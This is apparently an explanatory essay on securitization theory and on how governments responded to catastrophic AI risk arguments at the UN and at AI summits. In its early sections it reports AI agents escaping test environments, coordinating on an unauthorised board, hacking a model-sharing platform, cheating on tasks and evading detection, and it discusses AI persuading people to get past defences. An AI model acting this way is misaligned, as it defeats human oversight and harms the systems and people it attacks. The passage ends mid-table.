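# Why catastrophic AI risk arguments persuade some governments and repel others

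## What governments are being asked to accept

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, causes the most concern, and companies in the United States and China build most of these models. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry back through the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control, and Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who cautioned in 1960 against giving machines purposes that conflict with human ones.

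In 2022, only five delegations raised AI in their speeches to the United Nations General Assembly. In September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Some governments now treat frontier AI as a possible catastrophe or a security threat. Others reject that description, or accept that the danger exists but oppose the proposed remedy.

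### The argument in five steps

Those who want governments to act on catastrophic AI risk are asking them to accept a chain of claims:

1. The capabilities of AI systems are rising fast.
2. People can misuse capable systems, and capable systems can escape human control.
3. The harm could be worldwide and irreversible.
4. Developers and markets will not prevent it unaided.
5. So governments must act, and must act together.

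*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) briefly sets out the whole chain of five claims. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped pioneer the methods behind current AI, delivered it on 23 September. The claims need different kinds of evidence, and a government can accept the earlier ones and still reject the next.

Few people now dispute that AI capabilities are rising, so the policy question is whether knowledge is keeping up. Bengio co-chairs a scientific panel that the UN set up to advise its members. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes his warning that AI is outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. The panel added that governing AI well takes scientific evidence, which may become clear only after the chance to use it has passed.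 Ministers are therefore being asked to spend money and political capital before they have proof.

The claim about misuse and escape has stronger support than it had a year earlier. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN panel described the episode in detail, as the Center on International Cooperation reports. In the Security Council speech, Bengio said that agents had escaped to cheat on their assigned tasks and had tried to avoid detection. So agents can leave containment against instructions. Whether a later system could permanently prevent people from regaining control depends on how far capabilities rise and how well defences keep pace.

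Worldwide, irreversible harm has, by its nature, no past case to point to. In the scientific panel's release, Bengio says that science cannot at present guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. This is weaker than a forecast because it gives no probability, and two governments can accept it while disagreeing completely about how much growth or freedom of action to give up because of it.

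Some developers themselves support the claim that developers and markets cannot be relied on to prevent disaster. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for safeguards that their own companies would have to obey. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, inferred from this that governments could not leave the prevention of disaster to such companies. Many listeners suspect a marketing stunt, since a firm that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Bengio acknowledged this suspicion and replied that many independent experts had validated the behaviour in question.

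The companies say they are in a race and none can slow down alone. Bengio disagreed. In his view, the race results from the companies' choices and they could slow down if they wanted to, but governments should not count on them doing so. Who is right hardly matters to the argument, because a government faces the same problem whether a company cannot stop or will not.

The last step in the argument, from national to joint regulation, is the largest. If markets fail, it follows that governments should regulate, but it follows that they should do so together only if no state can protect itself alone. Bengio told the Council that none can. A government with the leading developers on its own soil may disagree. US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice, but he rejected any "globalist scheme"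 to control it, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). That position allows a government to worry about AI but not to accept an outside authority.

"Acting together" also covers remedies that differ greatly in strictness. Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and to require liability insurance. He also wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they release it. Amodei's proposals are lighter. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists them as narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to check what a model can do and whether others are keeping their commitments; and common testing standards,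 with a system for reporting serious incidents. A state might readily share incident reports but still refuse to let foreigners decide what its companies may train.

### Misuse, concentration of power and loss of control

Bengio told the Security Council about three threats. They differ in who does the harm, and so in what a government would have to do about it.

Catastrophic misuse means using AI to do great damage on purpose. Bengio's example was terrorists, and Amodei's was biological weapons. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued at the same meeting that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. In these cases the AI does what its user wants, so the natural remedy is to restrict access to dangerous capabilities.

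Power could become concentrated without a terrorist attack or a malfunction. A few companies or states could gain so large a lead that everyone else has to live with their decisions, and Bengio complained that a small group in a handful of countries was already making choices that affect everyone. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, between a few companies and the rest, and between a few countries and the rest of the world. According to Xinhua, he proposed more open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. This conflicts with restricting access to prevent misuse. Such restrictions keep dangerous tools from terrorists, but they can also leave those tools with the few companies and countries that already have them, which gives governments without a frontier company of their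 own reason for concern.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims that people did not intend and cannot stop it pursuing. Bengio explained the mechanism at a gathering of diplomats and executives at the UN that same month. According to the news report *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), serious risk arises when three conditions meet:

- the system has a misaligned goal, that is, one its makers did not intend;
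- it is capable enough to pursue that goal;
- its surroundings allow it to act.

Removing any one of these conditions reduces the danger, so developers try to instil the right goals, test models in closed environments and monitor what they do. Bengio thought the testing and monitoring were necessary but inadequate by themselves. A system does not need to defeat a technical barrier if it can persuade a person to do something that serves its objective. Bengio said that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves the problem of instilling the right goals, some AI systems will almost certainly be smart enough to get through the defences.

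### Catastrophic and existential

Writers on AI often use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a decline in humanity's potential from which it cannot recover. A catastrophe can be far smaller. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen that killed fifty million people, that would be catastrophic, but humanity would survive and eventually rebuild. Loss of control could be either. A system that escaped its makers for a month and shut down hospitals might cause a catastrophe, while one that people could never again overrule would be existential under this definition even if it killed nobody.

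A minister who regards human extinction by AI as science fiction may still accept that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. When advocates present the two claims together, doubt about extinction can lead to doubt about weapons. Delangue raised a related concern at the Security Council, warning that science-fiction imagery could frighten the public and should not drive decisions.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways an existential catastrophe might come about. In the usual, "decisive" account, it is a sudden, irreversible event, typically caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must happen in a single moment like this. Kasirzadeh also proposes an "accumulative" route, in which lesser harms such as misinformation, the erosion of privacy and economic disruption build up and weaken societies until some shock causes a collapse they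 cannot reverse. One of the comparisons is to climate change, where no single emission does much harm. If the accumulative account is right, a government that cares about bias or disinformation but has no interest in superintelligence is already working on part of the existential problem. The account is weakest in assuming a threshold of accumulated damage beyond which societies cannot recover, because Kasirzadeh leaves open where that threshold lies.

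Diplomats use terms like "existential threat" more loosely than philosophers do. Shortly before the 2026 General Assembly, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as three existential threats. Inequality is far from an extinction risk, but it fits the accumulative account fairly well.

### The forums

Governments have argued about AI risk mainly in two settings, a series of summits and the UN.

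The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Kenya and Singapore, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a statement that the United States and Britain declined to sign. New Delhi hosted the first summit in a developing country in February 2026, and Geneva will host the next in 2027. Britain called its meeting a "safety" summit, France an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) argue in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that Paris and New Delhi clearly moved away from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions. They write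 as critics who wanted civil society groups to have a larger part in the programme.

A summit declaration is a political promise with no legal force, but a UN Security Council decision binds states because all UN members agreed in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council is responsible for international peace and security, and five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) are permanent and can veto a decision. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, where delegates weighed the technology's risks against its rewards, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In December 2024, the United States made an AI briefing a signature event of its month chairing the Council, according to a United Nations transcript.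 The September 2026 meeting was the first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Such briefings create no obligations. To adopt a binding rule on frontier AI, the Council would need at least the United States and China not to veto it.

The General Assembly is the UN's other main arena. Every member state has one vote, which gives weight to the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries that negotiate jointly at the UN. For the most part, the Assembly can only make recommendations. In September 2024 the member states agreed to create two new bodies for AI, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution founding them, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

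One thing governments are being asked to accept is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Geo News' *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI* (2025) reported that its 40 experts serve three-year terms and assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel advises and has no power to regulate.

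The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Its first session closed in Geneva on 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. Wang and Chen (2026), in a Chinese-language Xinhua survey of the Geneva session, describe its purpose as ensuring that AI governance reflects the priorities of all countries and that all of them share the benefits. Accordingly, much of the discussion in Geneva concerned access. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for more opportunities for the billions of people whom the technology has not reached, and that delegates discussed the digital divide alongside human rights. A United Nations draft of the founding resolution (2025) had also limited both bodies to non-military AI. A state that regards AI as a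 matter of war and peace would have to take that part of its case elsewhere, most obviously to the Security Council.

### The split of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on the Finnish president's website. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The prime ministers of Norway and Singapore and the president of Kenya were among the first to sign.

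The next day Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly. The day after that, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, as ABC News reported. China, the other leading developer, does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). India was not among the first signatories of the call, but this is weaker evidence of opposition than the American refusal because other leaders can still endorse the text.

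Neither wealth nor ignorance of the argument explains this pattern. Norway and Singapore are rich and Kenya is not, yet all three backed oversight. The United States and India both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm. Three years later, the United States was leading the opposition to international control, and India had not joined the call for it.

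## Securitization: how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The United States and India did not securitize AI by signing the Bletchley Declaration, because they acknowledged a danger but did not agree to any such measures. An attempt to securitize an issue is called a securitizing move, and the people it addresses can reject it.

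### Security as something a speaker does

For much of the Cold War, specialists took security to mean military defence. In the 1980s reformers wanted to broaden the term to include pollution, welfare and migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver asked what changes when a government calls something a security issue, a question he thought both camps had skipped. He drew on the idea from the philosophy of language that some utterances do things instead of describing them, as when somebody makes a promise or names a ship. He argued that a state representative who calls a development a matter of security moves it into a different area of politics and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block it.

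Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of the idea in the book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars call them the Copenhagen School.

On this account, a government can securitize a harmless technology or ignore a lethal one, because whether it has securitized an issue is a separate question from whether the danger is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply the theory to American statements about AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They stress that a successful securitization means that somebody persuasively portrayed the issue as a threat to survival, which may or may not be true.

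Wæver was wary of securitization because officials can use the security label to take control of an issue and shut down argument about it, and he saw no easy way to stop them. The communist governments of Eastern Europe treated almost any contact with the West as a threat to the state, which gave them a pretext for repression. In the 1970s, West German leaders tried to reassure those governments so that they would have fewer excuses. Wæver argued for "less security, more politics" and called the return of an issue to ordinary debate "desecuritization." A government today might take AI risk seriously but still resist the security label because it distrusts what officials do with such labels.

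### The parts of a securitizing move

*Securitization Theory* (Balzacq, 2011) takes an example from ancient Athens, a speech by the orator Demosthenes that contains every part of a securitizing move. Demosthenes wanted the citizens to resist Philip of Macedon, whose power was growing, and asked them to vote for fifty warships and a standing force in which they would serve in person.

A securitizing actor presents an issue as a threat to survival, as Demosthenes did when he warned Athens about Philip of Macedon. In 1995 Wæver reserved this role for elites who speak for the state, but later writers also count campaigners, experts and armed civilian groups. Under Wæver's definition, Bengio's speech to the Security Council in September 2026 could not securitize AI by itself, because a scientist has no state powers to invoke. A government would have to adopt his warning.

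In the securitization literature, Wæver used "existential threat" to mean a development that could end a state's capacity to govern itself, so that every other question becomes irrelevant unless the state deals with this one first. Philosophers who write about human extinction use the phrase differently, for threats to humanity's survival. A country that expects a few foreign companies to end up making its main decisions faces an existential threat in Wæver's sense, even if nobody would die.

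The referent object is the thing under threat, in this case Athens. Wæver insisted in 1995 that the concept of security refers to the state, and he called "global security" an unclear term. Scholars now accept referent objects ranging from individuals to humanity, and they call it macrosecuritization when the referent object is humanity.

The citizens who would vote were the audience, the people whose agreement the move needs. The warships and the standing force were the measures. In the 1998 book, these must be extraordinary, meaning that they break rules that would otherwise bind the actor, as secrecy or emergency powers do. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde did not require that anyone adopt such measures, only that the claim gain enough "resonance" to make them defensible.

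The 1998 book also lists three conditions that help a move succeed. The claim should present a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker should have authority with the audience. The threat should have features people already associate with danger, as tanks at a border do.

Some AI warnings resemble familiar security threats more than others. Buzan and Wæver both noted that environmental damage fits awkwardly into security thinking because nobody intends it, while the field developed around hostile intent. Terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen have hostile intent and a familiar kind of weapon. An AI system that escapes control has neither in a form that defence ministries recognise, so advocates who lead with loss of control probably have the harder case to make.

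### What counts as acceptance

"Resonance" is hard to observe, and much of the later work tries to replace it with something a researcher could check.

*Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (Roe 2008) examines Britain's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq and distinguishes two kinds of support. The public gives moral support when it agrees that an issue is a security matter, and Parliament gives formal support when it authorises extraordinary means. Roe treats these as two stages, identification and then mobilisation, and finds formal support more crucial. Tony Blair, the prime minister, failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, and Britain went to war. A leader's signature on the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* is closer to moral support, because it commits no parliament to a law or a budget.

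Balzacq used the distinction to identify the audience that matters, the "empowering audience", which has a direct causal connection with the issue and can enable the actor to adopt the measures. Balzacq observes that governments can often launch a military action without the UN Security Council's support but generally need their own legislature's. Leaders still seek the wider public's support, because winning a legislative vote without it can badly damage their credibility.

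A country contains several audiences, which judge security claims differently. In a chapter of Balzacq's volume, the political scientist Mark Salter distinguishes elite, technocratic, scientific and popular settings, each with its own rules about who may speak and what counts as proof. His main case is Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme that would have searched card purchases, prescriptions, emails and travel bookings for signs of terrorism. The Pentagon's research agency funded it in January 2002, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, approved it despite the doubts of a review committee of scientists and civil libertarians. Librarians and privacy campaigners then made it a public issue, and the Senate cut off its funding in July 2003. The protesters agreed that terrorism threatened the United States, but they opposed letting the state collect the data.

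Salter draws four questions from such cases: whether the audience regards the issue as a proper subject for politics, whether it accepts that the threat is existential, whether it accepts the proposed solution, and whether it grants new or emergency powers. Salter counts a move as successful only if official discourse, budgets or policy change, a stricter test than the 1998 book's.

The meaning of a claim also depends on its context. Balzacq argues that listeners understand the language of security partly from its dictionary meaning and partly from their own experience. Demosthenes, for example, appealed to experience when he reminded the Athenians that they had once beaten Sparta. Context includes both the immediate setting, such as a summit or a budget meeting, and much broader influences, such as class, region and culture. A call for emergency powers over AI is therefore likely to sound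 different in a country where a past government used such powers to jail its opponents.

A securitizing move succeeds when an audience with the power to grant or withhold the proposed measures agrees that the issue threatens survival and then authorises them through a vote, budget, law or order. This definition of acceptance follows Salter's stricter standard because outsiders can check whether a budget was approved, but not whether an argument resonated. One drawback is that a slow legislature can look like an unwilling one.

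### Four levels of agreement

Roe and Salter were studying a single government at a time. When one group of states tries to persuade another, a remedy also needs a place where states decide on it and an institution to run it. Extending their work to that situation gives four levels of agreement:

1. The danger is real.
2. It is a security matter.
3. The proposed remedy is right.
4. The proposed forum should decide.

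Salter asks whether an audience grants new powers. Among states, there is also the question of the forum, because it matters a great deal who would hold those powers.

Marenda, an invented country, has middling incomes, good universities and no frontier AI company. Its health ministry concludes that AI could help someone build a pathogen, and the cabinet agrees. The president then treats the danger as a security threat by moving responsibility for AI from the technology ministry to the national security council, and the intelligence service sets up a unit to monitor it.

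Several rich states then propose a treaty that would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model above a certain capability. A board of the states that host those developers would issue the licences. Marenda rejects the licensing because its hospitals and small firms run on models that anyone can download, and it expects they would have to rent models from foreign companies instead. It also rejects the board, on which it would have no seat, and asks the General Assembly to decide.

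Marenda has the same voting record as a state whose president thinks AI risk is fiction. Another briefing on pathogens might persuade that president but would not change Marenda's position. Offering a seat on the board and an exemption for models already in use might win Marenda's support, though it would not interest the president.

A government can regulate AI without first treating it as a security threat. A health or trade minister, for example, could support Bengio's licensing proposal as ordinary product regulation. Advocates who insist on the security label first may lose the support of governments that would have accepted the rule.

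### Objections and replies

Critics have long complained that nobody can say exactly who the audience is. Stritzel (2007) found the Copenhagen School's argument often too vague and pointed out that researchers cannot always tell which audience matters or when it "is persuaded". *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), reports that Buzan and Wæver themselves conceded that the audiences for global threats are very difficult, if not impossible, to identify. This makes the theory harder to apply to AI. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, goes further and rejects both the need for an approving audience and the insistence that threats be existential.

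Securitization theory is often vague about which audience must accept that an issue is a threat. The best reply is Balzacq's concept of the empowering audience, the people whose formal consent a measure needs, because a researcher can identify them before anyone makes a speech. For a licensing law, they are the legislature. For a binding Security Council rule on frontier AI, they are the Council's members, above all the five with vetoes. The concept is less helpful for slow changes in public feeling, where the relevant audience remains vague.

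Other critics think the theory focuses on speeches and overlooks routine administrative work. The political sociologist Didier Bigo studies police officers, border guards and intelligence staff. *‘Securitization’ revisited* summarises his research as showing that professionals who deal with different problems have come to share one social space, and so treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking all as security matters. Jef Huysmans adds that databases and computer networks often shape a problem before politicians frame it. Ordinary laws can have the same effect, as they did when states created waiting zones for migrants inside airports. In such cases no leader declares an emergency, and nobody puts the question to the public.

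This objection is largely right, and it means researchers should look at what governments do as well as what they say. A government might deny at every summit that AI is a security issue while its intelligence service hires a large AI staff. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency already help oversee AI, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report. But there is still an audience, since, as Salter replies, someone has to approve the budget, amend the regulation or adopt the technology. That audience may be a finance committee, whose minutes a researcher could study.

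Wilkinson (2007) makes a more basic criticism in *The Copenhagen School on Tour in Kyrgyzstan*, arguing that securitization theory is unsuited to empirical work outside the West. In Wilkinson's view, the Copenhagen School, which developed the theory, presumes that European ideas of state and society are universal. Wilkinson calls this the "Westphalian straitjacket", after the 1648 peace that conventionally marks the start of the system of sovereign states. The school also focuses entirely on speech and leaves out other forms of expression, such as physical action. A researcher who listens only for speeches will therefore produce a Westernised account of events in which people acted without making speeches.

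Mohammed Ayoob, a scholar of security in the developing world, argued in the 1990s that newer states worry mainly about threats from inside their borders, because their governments are still establishing their authority. If so, such a government may be trying to protect its own hold on the country. Wæver described a similar difference within Europe during the Cold War. Western states had secure domestic legitimacy and thought of security in military terms, while communist states feared their own populations and extended the concept to economics and foreign contacts.

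Scholars outside Western Europe have used the theory anyway. Bilgin (2011), in *The politics of studying securitization?*, examines its reception in Turkey and calls its growing presence outside Western Europe somewhat unanticipated. Juha Vuori has applied it to the Chinese government's treatment of the Falungong religious movement. He shows that officials in undemocratic states also use security language, whether to win support for a new measure, deter opponents, justify past acts or keep control. Vuori concludes that the underlying concern everywhere is to safeguard legitimacy. Wilkinson and others dispute that any single logic holds everywhere.

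The terms actor, audience and referent object still seem to apply outside Europe, but researchers cannot assume that the state is the natural protector there or that the decisive argument takes place in public. A government that won its independence within living memory may accept that AI is dangerous but see foreign inspectors as the more immediate threat.

### Evidence that a move failed

*'Securitization' revisited* acknowledges that the literature has focused more on successes than on failures. Salter sorts failures by the stage at which they occur. Some attempts fail because the audience does not see the issue as political, or does not believe that it threatens survival. Others fail later, when the audience accepts both points but rejects the proposed solution or withholds the powers requested.

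Officials can accept that a threat exists and still refuse the powers requested to meet it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Canada created an agency to screen air passengers. In a review that ended in 2006, the agency asked for more powers, including better access to intelligence and freedom to profile passengers by their behaviour. An expert panel and the transport minister agreed that terrorism threatened aviation but limited the agency to screening.

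Securitization can also fail among the elites who use it, which is how Wæver interprets the collapse of the Eastern European regimes in 1989. These regimes had lacked public legitimacy for decades and had survived by calling each challenge a threat to order. In 1989 the elites themselves stopped believing, and nobody wanted to declare another threat. Wæver adds that a government risks its authority whenever it declares a threat to its survival, because it may then fail to block that threat.

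To call a securitizing move a failure, a researcher needs a record of someone claiming that the issue is a security threat, an audience with the power to grant the requested measure, an occasion on which that audience could have decided, and a refusal. The refusal may be a vote against the measure, a funding cut, or a review that endorses the warning but rejects the powers. A proposal that its sponsors let drop is weaker evidence, since they may have run out of time. If a government accepted the measures and later repealed them, the original move succeeded and the repeal is desecuritization.

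A government's silence about AI is weak evidence that it rejects the argument for catastrophic risk, since its delegation may have no specialist to send. The many General Assembly speeches that raised AI in September 2026 show that governments are interested, but an interested government may not accept even that the danger is catastrophic. The lack of a binding Security Council rule on frontier AI counts as a refusal only if a member has proposed a draft that was voted down or abandoned for lack of support.

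## A threat to humanity, a threat to the nation, or a risk to be managed

Suppose a company trains a model that could guide a small group through making a new pathogen. Three governments might all call the model dangerous but want different responses, because they disagree about what it threatens and where the danger comes from.

A government that sees AI as a threat to humanity will point out that pathogens cross borders, so everyone is in danger from the technology and from anybody who misuses it. Buzan and Wæver discussed claims on this scale in a 2009 article on macrosecuritization. The term covers claims that anything larger than a state is under threat, including the ways of life that the two Cold War blocs claimed to defend, but for AI the most important version is the widest, a threat to humanity as a whole. No country can protect humanity alone, so the remedies are joint ones, such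 as a moratorium, shared inspection or a single international project. All of them restrict what a state may do on its own territory.

A government preoccupied with a rival will see the same model as a strategic advantage. In national securitization, a foreign power threatens the state, and the remedy is to get the technology first and keep it from that power. This framing leads to secrecy, subsidies, export controls and military programmes, and it makes slowing down look reckless.

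Other governments will treat the model as a hazard of a growing industry. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, named this approach "riskification" in a 2012 article on climate change. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, explain that a threat looms and causes harm directly, while a risk is a set of conditions that make later harm possible. Because there is no enemy to defeat, a government works on these conditions through testing, licences, insurance and incident reports, and has to keep doing so for as long as people use the technology.

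Speakers often combine these framings, and the remedy they ask for is usually a better guide to their framing than the words they use. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a transcript of a Security Council debate, Bengio warns that AI could irreversibly escape human control and put all of humanity at risk, and he asks governments to plan for this even if the probability is small. His focus on a threat to all of humanity comes from macrosecuritization, while his reasoning about probability and his later proposal to license AI like medicines come from risk management.

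### Why great powers leave dangers in place

The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote in 2020 that security studies lacked a framework for threats to human survival. By 2023 he was trying to explain why the great powers so often fail to deal with such threats. He argued that two accounts of the danger compete. One describes a threat to humanity that calls for mutual restraint, and the other a threat to the nation that calls for strength. Sears found that when the national account wins, joint action tends to fail, and what governments do instead often makes matters worse.

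Sears compared ten attempts to have something treated as a threat to humanity. Four were about nuclear weapons: international control of atomic energy, proliferation, nuclear winter and prohibition. Two were about the climate, framed first as "global warming" and later as "climate emergency." The others were about biological weapons, the ozone hole, biodiversity loss and AI. He studied three cases in detail and the rest more briefly.

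Sears counted a case as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to authority had called an issue an existential threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary action to escape it, but states had then not done enough to reduce or neutralise the danger. To explain these failures, Sears examined whether the great powers had agreed that the threat to humanity came before their other concerns.

Atomic energy is the clearest failure. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work. The United States wanted the controls in place before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. Each thought losing an arms race was more dangerous than having one. But the ozone hole, nuclear winter, non-proliferation and biological weapons were at least partial successes, so the pattern is only a tendency.

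The definition of failure is the weakest part of this. It covers both warnings that nobody believed and warnings that everybody believed but answered inadequately, so a government that doubts the danger gets the same code as one that rejects the remedy. Whether a response was "enough" also depends on the researcher's judgement. For example, nuclear weapons still exist but no state has used one in war since 1945, which a reader could call a success or a failure.

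Cause is hard to establish too. Intense rivalry might lead governments both to describe a danger as a threat to the nation and to fail to cooperate on it, in which case changing how people talk about the danger would change little. The ten cases are also not fully independent, since they involve only six dangers and the climate campaigns overlapped.

Two of Sears's successes suggest a narrower version of the thesis, that national framing harms cooperation most when the rival itself is the threat, and less when both rivals fear somebody else. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when they agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and to ban biological ones. They could cooperate on proliferation because each feared that third countries would get the bomb, so limiting its spread served both national interest and the safety of humanity. The biological weapons treaty was weaker.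 It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme after signing it.

### The race with China

The best-known account of AI as a national security matter is "Situational Awareness", a long 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that AI would soon surpass people, that the US government would take over its development, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. One critic, who used Sears's thesis to argue that the essay was dangerous, counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity" in it. Of its seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly referred to a danger from AI itself.

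The main criticism of writing that frames AI as a national security threat is that it helps create the race it predicts. Once officials equate a lead in AI with national survival, they will hurry whether or not a competitor is close behind. American officials did something like this in the late 1950s over a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Security agencies also make decisions in private, which shuts out the scientists most likely to urge caution.

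Aschenbrenner argued that racing need not sacrifice safety, because a country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making its systems safe, while a country two months ahead could not. He also thought the technical problem could be solved in about that time. The dispute therefore depends on whether a government that has spent years treating its lead as a matter of survival would ever agree to use it up. The critic thinks the government would first have to undo its own security framing, and Cold War experience gives some support to that view. The word counts are weaker evidence, since they measure one writer's emphasis rather than any government's policy.

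Governments do use the race as an argument against regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country must give up safety rules in order to win. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, though the ban did not become law. Abiri identifies three assumptions behind such proposals:

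- a lead gained by deregulating will last;
- rules slow innovation substantially;
- moving faster makes a country safer overall.

Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Those figures cover only test scores from an early stage of the contest, so they are a poor guide to how long a lead in computing power would last. Abiri's argument about safety is stronger. Unregulated models can help an enemy run disinformation campaigns or a terrorist build a weapon, so even a government that cares only about its own country has a national-security reason to regulate them.

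### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry give campaigners reasons to be cautious about always speaking for humanity, even if national framing does great harm. They were responding to Sears's 2020 proposal for "existential security", which kept the usual logic of security but replaced the state with humankind.

Hobson and Corry doubt that security logic can extend to humanity as a whole. It developed in national security institutions after 1940, where a sovereign decides what the threat is and how to respond. Humanity has no sovereign, so someone would have to decide on its behalf, and they expect this to be a global security elite working within existing hierarchies. They warn of "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity." They also note that past empires did not count many people as human, and that states have used violence in the name of civilisation.

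Hobson and Corry also worry about mixing threat and risk. An emergency can end, but the conditions that make a catastrophe possible never quite disappear, so a state that takes emergency powers against a risk may keep them indefinitely. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", in which the possibility of a civilisation-ending invention leads to worldwide surveillance and preventive policing.

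This objection is about who decides, so it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and it applies to some remedies more than others. A rule that mainly restrained American and Chinese developers would limit the strongest states, while a licensing board run by those states would strengthen them. Sears can count nuclear non-proliferation as a partial success because the number of nuclear states stayed small. A government without nuclear weapons can describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one that let five countries keep theirs and told everybody else to do without. That government would have good reason to ask whose interests a great power represents when it claims to speak for humanity.

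### What governments said at the Security Council

The UN Security Council has been a test of these framings since its first meeting on AI in July 2023. There, China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China was already worried about loss of control, and the United States about what certain governments might do with AI.

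All three framings appeared in a debate that South Korea chaired in September 2025. Bengio warned of a threat to humanity. António Guterres asked for a ban on lethal weapons that operate without human control and insisted that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, feared a "silicon curtain" between countries with the technology and countries without it. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, predicted a flood of very powerful AI and called "resilience" the way forward, the United Nations reported. His answer treats AI as a risk to be managed, because resilience assumes that the hazard will remain.

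Kratsios answered in national terms for the United States, telling the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy and that the United States would remain the leader in AI, according to the Lexington Institute's approving commentary, *Kratsios On AI*. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to his ministry's account, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). On 31 December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security, which the Council's other eleven members did not join. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the statement as acknowledging both the technology's potential and significant risks from irresponsible use.

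By the meeting of 23 September 2026, with agents having escaped their developers' control that summer, the positions were clearer. They can be set against the four levels of agreement:

| Government | Is the danger real? | Is it a security matter? | What remedy? | Which forum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ordinary risks yes, extinction no | Yes, as a matter of American leadership | National oversight, no new global structures | Washington, with bilateral talks |
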